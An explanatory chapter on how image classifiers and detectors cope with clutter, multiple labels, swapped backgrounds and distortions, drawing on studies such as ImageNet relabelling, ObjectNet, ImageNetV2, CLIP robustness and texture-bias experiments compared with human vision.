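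Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to identify something small from the corner of their eye, because they can look straight at it. This removes much of the change in position. Each eye movement also shifts the whole image on the retina, but the brain has information about the movement it has just ordered. *Motor-related signals support localization invariance for stable visual perception* (Benucci, 2022) tested in a computer model whether this information could help with recognition. A convolutional network that received movement signals along with shifted images learned to classify them faster and coped better with noise. Some of its units also changed their activity with each movement, much as researchers have observed in the brain during rapid eye movements. An ordinary image classifier receives one still photograph and no movement signal.

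## Several objects and unfamiliar backgrounds

In most of the tests with shifted and cropped pictures, each picture shows one main object. An ordinary photograph of a desk may contain a mug, a book, a keyboard and a lamp, and each can make the others harder to recognise. A system has to work out which pixels belong to which object. If it can give only one label, it also has to choose which object to name.

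### Which pixels belong together

Suppose a mug with a bright side (0.8) and a duller side (0.6) stands next to a grey book (0.5), in front of a dark wall (0.1). A row of six pixels across them might look like this:

```
wall   mug    mug    book   book   wall
0.1    0.8    0.6    0.5    0.5    0.1
```

A simple program that starts a new object wherever the brightness changes by more than a set threshold can't separate the mug from the book without also splitting the mug in two. The two sides of the mug differ by 0.2, while the mug and the book differ by only 0.1. As with joined handwritten digits, the program would find the boundary more easily if it had already identified the objects.

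Most networks don't separate the objects first. Their filters combine whatever pixels lie close together, so deep in the network, a measurement of the mug usually includes part of the book.

The last step of an ordinary classifier then makes the objects compete. The network gives every label a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

```
share of a label = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all labels
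```

If "mug" and "book" both score 4 and every other label scores very low, each gets a share of about half. If better light on the book raises its score to 5, its share rises to 73% and the mug's falls to 27%, although nothing about the mug has changed.

### Photographs with several valid labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, which often reflects the search that found it. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), ImageNet's creators searched the web for each label and then asked people whether each result contained that object. They told these people to ignore clutter and didn't show them the other possible labels. A picture of a whole desk found by searching for "monitor" would therefore keep the label "monitor".

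Tsipras and colleagues asked people to identify every object in 10,000 ImageNet test images and to choose the main one. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on these 2,156 images than overall, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the image as correct. For 650 of the 2,156, most people chose a main object other than the one in the official label.

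Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled all 50,000 images in the test set. They kept the old label where six networks all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each label the networks had proposed. Some of ImageNet's distinctions were meaningless, such as its separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The best networks were wrong about 11% of the time by the old labels and about 9% by the new ones. When a recent network disagreed with the old label and only one of the two answers was valid, the network was now right more often than the old label.

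*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a later review of network answers still counted as mistakes on images with several labels. Nearly half were valid alternatives, but human reviewers could readily identify about 40% as errors.

A single label can also make a network look better than it is. According to Beyer and colleagues' labels, more than three-quarters of the images in the class "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but one leading network matched it 71% of the time. It had apparently learned which object the ImageNet label usually refers to. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found that networks often predicted "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, where people considered the military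 uniform the main object.

The number of images with several valid labels depends partly on how closely the annotators look. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and at first asked them to mark every visible object. The annotators found objects they could recognise only by zooming in and looking at the surroundings, so the researchers limited the task to objects that stand out. Even so, a third of the images had several valid labels, compared with 15% in Beyer's set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong.

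With the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a strong network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of any gain comes from accepting more answers, but the difference between the two models suggests that the old labels understated the accuracy of models that hadn't learned ImageNet's labelling conventions.

One remedy is to train the network to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so that a book in the image doesn't lower the score for a mug. Beyer and colleagues did this and also removed about a tenth of the training images, whose labels didn't match a strong network's predictions. ResNet50 trained this way was 84.1% accurate on the new labels, compared with 81.6% when trained for equally long with the usual method.

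### A pasted object that changes the others

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, but one object can still affect how it detects the others. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed this in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped finding a cup and some books that the elephant didn't touch.

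To measure how often this happens, they pasted objects into 29 images and moved each object across the picture in steps of five pixels. They matched the detector's boxes before and after, and scored each pair's overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical boxes). Missing or relabelled objects scored 0. A position counted as affected if the average score for the original objects fell below 0.5.

| Positions included | Share affected |
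|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% |
| The pasted object covers at most a fifth of any other object | 6.7% |
| The pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% |

Much of the effect therefore comes from hiding part of an object, which can make it hard for anyone to recognise. The result in the last row is harder to explain this way, because every original object was still fully visible.

In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box around the cat made no difference. When Rosenfeld and colleagues also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". Pixels that weren't part of the cat, both inside and outside the box, were influencing the label.

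A pasted object may also affect a distant one through the way detectors choose between overlapping boxes. A detector first proposes many boxes, then keeps the most confident ones and deletes those that overlap them. If the pasted object lowers the detector's confidence in one box, the detector can keep an overlapping box that it would otherwise have deleted, and then delete a third box further away because it overlaps the second.

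Pasting also creates unnaturally sharp edges, and few training photographs show an elephant in a living room. But copying an object to another place in the same picture caused similar errors, so the strange combination can't be the only reason. In one such picture, a detector labelled a cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television. The edges could still have contributed, and 29 images are too few to estimate how often detectors fail on ordinary photographs.

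A detector can also pick the wrong object when nobody has pasted one into the image. In November 2020, The Verge reported that an automatic camera filming a match for viewers at home at the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle repeatedly followed the linesman's bald head instead of the ball. Both look small, pale and round from a distance, but a human camera operator would tell them apart by seeing that the head belonged to a man running along the touchline.

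### Animals at new locations

Researchers can use wildlife cameras to test recognition against unfamiliar backgrounds without pasting objects into images. These cameras, called camera traps, stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the view. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal.

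The researchers trained a network on pictures of animals taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. They tested it separately on pictures taken at the same locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new locations. All the locations were in the same region, so the animals were broadly the same. The researchers also repeated the experiment with each picture cropped to the animal. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

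| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the errors, but the network was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new location as at a familiar one. Some of the remaining difference may come from background left inside the rectangular crop, and some from the cameras, which differed in type, angle and whether their flash was infrared or white. The experiment therefore measures the overall effect of a new location and can't separate the effect of the scenery from that of the camera.

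Collecting more pictures at the same places improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. On cropped pictures from new locations, accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each training location and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a network needed about 20 times as many examples of a species to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones.

Finding the animal transferred much better than naming it. The detector's score, which measures how well it finds animals without false alarms, fell only from about 77% to 71%, and by about one point when the detector could use its most confident answer from a short burst of pictures.

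Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a practical remedy for this in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general detector finds and crops the animals in pictures from any region, and biologists train a classifier for their own region on a smaller set of labelled pictures. *Elephants and Algorithms* (2023), a review of elephant monitoring, describes one such detector, MegaDetector, as transferring easily to new environments. Identifying the species is still a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) uses Beery's pictures and pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

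### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and gave them new backgrounds, to separate the effect of the background from that of the camera. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. In one version, the new background came from another photograph of the same class. In another, it came from a photograph of a class chosen at random. A third version showed only a background, and an answer counted as correct if it named the class of the missing object.

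The table compares two copies of ResNet50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

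Cutting and pasting reduces accuracy even when the background still suits the object, probably because it leaves visible traces. The difference between the second and third rows is therefore the best measure of how much a network depends on the background. It was 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second. Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, it ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They tested whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained this increase, but neither had much effect.

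Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at guessing the object from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. They had improved at using both the object and its surroundings.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, which gave no clue to what the object was. This raised accuracy on randomly swapped backgrounds by 17 points, and the network did little better than guessing when shown only the background. But it became less accurate on the original photographs, where the background often helps. ObjectNet, discussed later, deliberately varies real backgrounds instead of pasting them in.

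### Shortcuts and useful context

The background affects a network's answer because it predicts the label in the training set. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network can get 95% of these pictures right with the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel", without learning anything about either animal. If half the cows and half the camels in a test set stand on grass and the rest stand on sand, the same rule is right only 50% of the time.

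Such a rule is also easy to learn. Grass covers much of the picture and has a texture that small filters can detect almost anywhere, while a cow's outline changes whenever it turns or lies down. Once the network has learned to use grass, only the remaining 5% of pictures do much to train it to recognise the cow itself. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the name "shortcut learning" for learning a rule that works on the usual tests but fails in other conditions. In a real example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial labelling service recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture, but its five most confident labels for a picture of a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

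The background can also help recognition. If a blurred shape in a bathroom picture could equally well be a hairdryer or a drill, and hairdryers are nine times as common as drills in bathrooms, then "hairdryer" has a 90% chance of being correct. If a sharper picture fits a drill 100 times better than a hairdryer, the odds become 100 to 9 in favour of the drill, or about 92%. A good recogniser would use the room when the object is unclear and mostly ignore it when the object is clear. The networks in Xiao's experiment gave the background too much weight even though people could recognise most of the objects easily.

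People use context too. In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed participants a scene, such as a kitchen, and then, very briefly, a single object. They identified objects that suited the scene about 80% of the time, but misleading ones, such as a mailbox after the kitchen, only about 40% of the time. With longer to look, hardly anyone would mistake a mailbox for a loaf of bread. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that people can recognise objects out of context but take longer to do so.

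Vision-language models may depend less on surroundings than networks trained on ImageNet. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet pictures tightly around the largest object in each, accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points for EVA-02 and by 5.6 for Gemma 4, an open vision-language model. EVA-02 was still more accurate on these crops, at 80.6% against 69.8%. On crops of all the marked objects, including very small ones, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58.0% and Gemma 4's to 59.7%. Losing the surroundings only partly explains the lower scores, because small crops also look blurred when enlarged.

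### Counting and scanning in 2026

Naming one object in a crowded picture is easier than keeping track of all of them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test whose tasks people solve by looking repeatedly at different parts of an image. It has 17 kinds of task, with five pictures for each. Some require following a path, such as a tangled rope, some require comparing shapes in different places, and five require scanning the whole image and counting. The table gives the number of correct answers out of five for GPT-5.5 and the average for three people.

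| What to count | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed areas in a network of lines | 0 | 5 |
| Separate groups of connected dots | 0 | 4.7 |
| Separate coloured regions, such as fields seen from the air | 2 | 5 |
| Shapes that appear exactly once among many duplicates | 1 | 4 |
| Closed loops in a tangle | 0 | 5 |

Over all 85 pictures, the three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Only an exact answer counted, so a model that found 11 of 12 regions got no credit. But the errors were systematic in the counting tasks, where every model tended to count too few objects and missed a larger share as the true number grew.

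Using more computation to answer helped only a little. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost almost a hundred times as much per picture. Zhang and colleagues also let three systems write and run their own image-processing programs. The best got 50.6% right but took about 14 minutes per picture, compared with 34 seconds for a person. The programs often failed on realistic textures, for example by treating a shadow or a crack between cobblestones as a line, and the models didn't detect these errors.

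Three participants are too few to show how much people vary, but they scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, so far above the models that a larger sample is unlikely to reverse the result. The small number of pictures is a bigger problem for comparing models with one another, since GPT-5.5 gave only two more correct answers than Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by October 2026, so these scores describe the models of mid-2026.

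The pictures in ActiveVision only partly resemble natural scenes. A program first drew random shapes and lines, and an image generator then turned them into realistic fields, stones or ropes. This gave Zhang and colleagues exact answers to score against, and the high human scores suggest that the generated pictures mostly still matched those answers. But the researchers deliberately chose shapes and positions that a short description can't capture. A photograph of a desk contains familiar objects with names, and a model can often answer a question about it without tracking every outline. ActiveVision's tasks are closer to counting cells under a microscope or tracing wires than to recognising a mug among books, so a score of 10.6% doesn't mean that the model fails on nine out of ten ordinary photographs.

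### Where people miss objects

People also have trouble with clutter, especially away from the centre of view. A letter off to the side that someone can read easily on its own may become unreadable when other letters stand near it, an effect called crowding. Poor sharpness therefore isn't the whole explanation. In 1970 Herman Bouma found that neighbours interfere if they are closer than about half the letter's distance from the centre of view, so a letter ten degrees to the side is affected by any neighbour within about five degrees. The viewer can still see that something is there, but its features seem to mix with those of its neighbours. The detector that mistook a cat for a zebra made a somewhat similar error.

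Looking straight at the letter usually solves the problem. People who took the ActiveVision test could move their eyes freely, and they would probably have scored much lower with only a single brief glimpse.

Even when they can move their eyes freely, people miss things they are searching for, especially rare ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as a security officer checks luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. According to Zhang and colleagues, radiologists never look directly at about 30% of the nodules they miss on chest X-rays, and look at the rest without reporting them.

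People can also miss an object in full view when it doesn't match their expectations. Trafton Drew and colleagues reported in 2013 that 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. In a 2017 study by Miguel Eckstein and colleagues, people searching computer-rendered rooms for everyday objects often missed an object, such as a toothbrush, when it was far too large for its surroundings. The deep networks tested in the study did not have this weakness. In ordinary rooms, searching only for things of a plausible size saves people time and helps them avoid false alarms.

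## ObjectNet: household objects photographed from varied angles

Researchers can photograph real objects in unusual places and positions instead of pasting objects onto new backgrounds. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had 5,982 paid workers do this in their own homes with their phones.

### How the photographs were taken

The researchers chose 313 classes of household object, such as mugs, hammers and chairs. For each photograph, they randomly picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera positions (above the object, beside it or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations, which gives 600 combinations. For example, a worker might have to lay a chair on its back in the bedroom and photograph it from above.

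The phone showed workers how to rotate each object by displaying a plain box with labels on two faces, such as the front and top of a chair. Rotations are hard to describe in words, and a picture of a chair might have led workers to look for a similar one. An animation turned the box from its normal position to the required one, and the box then stayed on the camera screen so that workers could line up the object with it. They usually got within about 20° of the requested rotation.

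Workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked every one and kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's test set. The most common reason for rejection, at 23% of the photographs, was that the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The checkers were told to reject only clear violations, so that they wouldn't remove photographs just for being hard to recognise.

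ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the photographs. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, so researchers can use those classes to test an ImageNet-trained network without further training.

### A fall of more than 40 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Each was 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% of the ObjectNet images right. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their scores on the two datasets remained large. In a preliminary test, seven people reached about 95%, although they only had to say which objects were present in the scene.

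To find the cause, the researchers compared ResNet-152's accuracy under different conditions. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera positions and 20 for rotations. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, which exaggerates the differences. A shared class has only about 40 photographs per room, so luck alone could produce a gap of more than ten points even if the room made no difference. These figures are weak evidence of how much each condition matters.

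A retraining experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet is hard to adapt to. The researchers made an exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class. Accuracy rose by 10 points, compared with an average of about 37 points for the same number of examples on 11 other collections. With 64 ObjectNet photographs per class, the network still got only 50% right. If the phone cameras or the look of people's homes had been the main problem, a few examples should have helped more.

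### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet's usually show one, and a network's answer counts as wrong if it names an object other than the labelled one. Borji (2021) argued in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that the test therefore mixed two tasks, finding an object and recognising it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the classes shared with ImageNet and gave networks only the part inside it.

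Accuracy on the cropped photographs was 10 to 15 points higher than the published results for whole photographs. When Borji ran the same networks on both, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. His accuracy on whole photographs was lower than the published figures, possibly because Barbu's team had averaged over altered copies of each image, so the size of the benefit from cropping is uncertain. For bananas, cropping raised one network's accuracy from 27% to 70%.

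Cropping also makes the object larger in the network's input and removes misleading surroundings, so the gain doesn't come only from removing rival objects. Borji estimated that, even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet would remain. He also found that some photographs had wrong labels, and that people could recognise others only after careful study or by reading the words on a package.

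Barbu's team described most ObjectNet images as fairly uncluttered, with the object near the centre and seldom hidden. In an interview, they said they had expected networks to do worse than people, but not by so much. They kept to their view after Borji's first analysis appeared in 2020. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported that extensive tests had found ObjectNet not significantly harder for people than ImageNet.

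In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues from the same group also cropped photographs from both collections around the object. Networks were still less accurate on the ObjectNet photographs, while people showed no such gap. Borji was right that the original comparison overstated the problem of recognition, but clutter explains only part of the networks' lower accuracy on ObjectNet.

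### A new test set made to match the old one

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet by design. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tested classifiers on new photographs that were as similar to the old ones as possible. They collected pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Paid workers then selected the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48, as workers had done for ImageNet.

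The researchers chose 10,000 of the new pictures, a set now known as ImageNetV2. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them than on the original test set. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues estimated that a drop of this size equaled about five years of progress.

The ranking of the networks hardly changed on the new set, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. These results count against one suspected cause, overfitting to the test set. Developers had compared their networks on the same test photographs for years and might have ended up with designs that suited those photographs in particular, but newer networks would then have lost some of their advantage on the new set.

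How the researchers used the workers' votes mattered more. For each picture, they recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. The average was 71% for the original test set. The researchers then built three new sets from the same pool of pictures.

| Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original |
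|---|---|---|
| A mix matched to the original's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first and the last. A small change in how people select test pictures can therefore change accuracy as much as years of work on networks.

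Even the matched set may have been harder than the researchers intended. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that a frequency based on about ten workers is only a rough estimate. A picture that 60% of all workers would select can easily get seven votes out of ten by chance. The new pool contained more pictures with low frequencies than ImageNet did, so more of the pictures that seemed to match did so only because chance had raised their measured frequency. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the fall in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

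Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to use ImageNet's labels and reported in 2020 that the five were about equally accurate on the old and new sets of pictures. Every network in the comparison did worse on the new set.

### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on ImageNet will usually be more accurate on new photographs too. A higher score on the new set alone therefore doesn't prove that a network copes better with change. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicted the scores on their matched set closely:

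```
new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
```

They suggested a simple model of why the scores line up. Each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. If both the noise in the answers and the difficulties follow bell curves, accuracy is:

```
accuracy = Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(spread of difficulty² + 1) )
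```

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the spread is 1 and the average difficulty of the old set is 0. A network with a skill of 1 gets 76% right, and one with a skill of 1.4 gets 84%. If the average difficulty of the new set is 0.5, they get 64% and 74%. The better network stays ahead and loses less. These invented numbers come close to the real results, although the only change is that the pictures are slightly harder. Recht and colleagues stressed that this is only a possible explanation.

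In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues used such trends to define effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the old ones. A network on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The value is positive only if the network does better on the new images than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the old ones.

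Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, according to Borji's summary. Robustness to artificial distortions, such as the noise and blur of ImageNet-C, only weakly predicted robustness to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied datasets reduced the drop in accuracy on naturally changed images but didn't eliminate it.

### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, departed from the trend far more than earlier networks did. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, which had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

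| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

For ImageNetV2, the line's formula predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero, while CLIP's is almost 6 points. On ObjectNet, CLIP beat ResNet-101 by about 40 points, a difference that does not appear in their ImageNet scores.

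CLIP's advantage depended partly on not having been trained on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training photographs, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. The classifier had apparently learned some patterns in ImageNet's photographs that don't hold in ObjectNet's, which were taken in people's homes.

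CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so the comparison couldn't show which differences mattered. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the training method, which matched each picture to its own caption.

Their most direct experiment tested the effect of captions separately from that of the images. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, where uploaders had written titles and descriptions. Fang's group recovered this text for more than 460,000 pictures and trained a model on the pictures and text in the same way as CLIP. The model was no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Models trained on more varied images were more robust, and the other four causes contributed little or nothing. The group concluded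 that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images.

But a huge collection of web pictures may help simply because it contains images so similar to the test images that a model hardly has to generalise. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study using LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They measured how similar each test image was to its closest match in ImageNet's training set. Then they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that match was, and trained CLIP models from scratch on the rest.

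Accuracy fell on some of the tests but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main explanation. Some other property of the training images must help, but the experiment didn't identify it. The experiment also relied on a network to measure which pictures are similar, and a person may group them differently.

A later study by the same group found a stronger effect for drawings and other artwork. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on these images than models whose training data included artwork. Much of CLIP's success with sketches therefore comes from the sketches in its training set. ObjectNet contains only photographs, so this finding does little to explain CLIP's gain on it.

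Models of the same general kind have continued to improve. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both released in 2025, each scored about 88% on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder scored 88.2%, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet, so unusual rooms and rotations do not inevitably cause the large drop in accuracy that Barbu and colleagues measured in 2019.

A model can score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet even if unusual views are no easier to recognize than usual ones, because the ObjectNet test usually has fewer classes to choose from. Models of this kind normally choose among the 113 classes that the two datasets share when tested on ObjectNet, but among 1,000 on ImageNet, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The ObjectNet score also leaves out that dataset's other 200 classes, which the ObjectNet team singled out in 2022 as largely unsolved.

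Contamination is another possible problem, because the photographs have been online since 2019 and could have entered later training sets. Barbu's team foresaw this and gave every photograph a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove. The border lets people recognise copies, but only if they can search the training data. The remaining difference between 88% and the 95% scored by people is also not a reliable measure of how far models still have to go, because the people had an easier task and some of the labels are wrong.

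### How long people need to look

An average score can also hide how a system does on difficult images. People take longer to recognise what is in some photographs than in others. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023) gives the example of something fuzzy on a couch that could be a pillow or a coat, until the viewer realises it is a friend's cat. Mayo and colleagues used this delay to measure how difficult an image is.

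Participants viewed photographs from 50 classes in ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped around the object. Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a backward mask for half a second. Participants then chose one of the 50 classes, with no time limit. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Nobody saw the same image twice. Seven people saw each of the 4,771 images at each duration, which gave 200,382 answers.

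An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most participants recognised it. If most were right at 100 milliseconds but not at 50, the minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. Participants had no time to move their eyes to a second part of the image at the five short durations, but had plenty at 10 seconds.

The participants worked online, where some screens keep an image visible for longer than intended. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the images and a fast screen. Accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half as high as online, but at 10 seconds it was close to 100%, about 10 points higher than online. People can evidently recognise the objects in almost all of these photographs given enough time and attention.

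People didn't need that long to recognize most of the photographs. Mayo and colleagues estimated that nearly 90% of a typical benchmark score comes from images that are easy for people. ObjectNet was hardly different from ImageNet in this respect, despite showing objects in unusual rooms and rotations. The shortage of hard images may come partly from how test images are selected, because a collection that keeps only pictures on which several people quickly agree will lose many hard ones.

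The shortage of hard images makes progress on them difficult to see. If 90 of every 100 test images are easy, a network that gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right scores 89.5% overall. Improving to 60% on the hard images raises its score by only two points.

Most of the networks in the study were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognise. In the laboratory, people given 10 seconds did almost equally well on easy and hard images. The gap between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet was also wider for harder images. In most families of networks, larger versions narrowed this gap on the easy images but barely changed it on the hard ones. CLIP was the exception. Its larger versions narrowed the gap on both, although the trend seemed to weaken for the largest. The researchers didn't know why CLIP was different. They tested only models that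 were public at the time.

What makes an image hard is also unclear. The hard ones often looked atypical, with poor lighting or something in front of the object. But Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times and the labels people had given to ImageNet photographs for features such as pose and lighting. Viewing times were more closely related to measurements from a network, which learned the hard images later in training and reached its final answer for them in later layers. The researchers used these two measurements, along with the size of the smallest deliberate alteration that would make the network misclassify an image, to sort images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy.

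People did well on the hard images only when they had time to look. With a brief glimpse, their accuracy fell steeply too.

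## Laboratory tests of people and networks on distorted images

Ordinary photographs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes one difficult. Researchers can control the difficulty by degrading a clear photograph by a measured amount. In 2017, a group at the University of Tübingen in Germany began giving the same degraded images to people and networks. People did far better in the early experiments, but by 2025 the best networks matched them on some distortions and surpassed them on others.

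### Twelve distortions in 2018

In 2018, Geirhos and his Tübingen colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet and, for most distortions, five or six people. As in 2017, the people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. They gave 82,880 answers. The researchers calculated a network's score for "dog" by adding up the probabilities it gave to all of ImageNet's dog breeds.

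The networks did about as well as people when the researchers removed the colours or replaced them with their opposites. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better when the researchers added random speckle, blurred the image, kept only its fine detail, rotated it or scrambled it locally.

People and networks also made different errors. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories even when they could hardly see the object, while each network put more of the images into just a few categories as the distortion grew. With strong speckle, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

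The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. Each beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training seldom helped with other distortions. One kind of speckle adds a random amount to every pixel, and another, called salt-and-pepper noise, turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on eight kinds of image, including one of these kinds of speckle, still got only 11% to 14% right on the other. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that exact speckle got more than 70%.

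People hadn't practised on most of these distortions either. Geirhos and his colleagues point out that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise things through one at a carnival parade. They had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as easy as the other speckled noise.

### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

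One possible reason for the networks' trouble with speckle is that they relied on texture, such as fur or wood grain, which speckle easily destroys. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, and used only original pictures that all four networks in the test had recognised. They told the ten participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

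| Observer | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were many such answers because the automatic blending made some images hard for everyone to recognise. Of ResNet-50's answers that matched one or the other, 77.9% matched the texture.

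Networks trained on ImageNet have little need to learn shapes because they can use texture as a shortcut, much as they can use grass to recognise cows. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks that examine small patches of an image separately and ignore how the patches fit together. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right label was among the network's first five answers 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches 9 pixels wide, the figure was still 70.0%.

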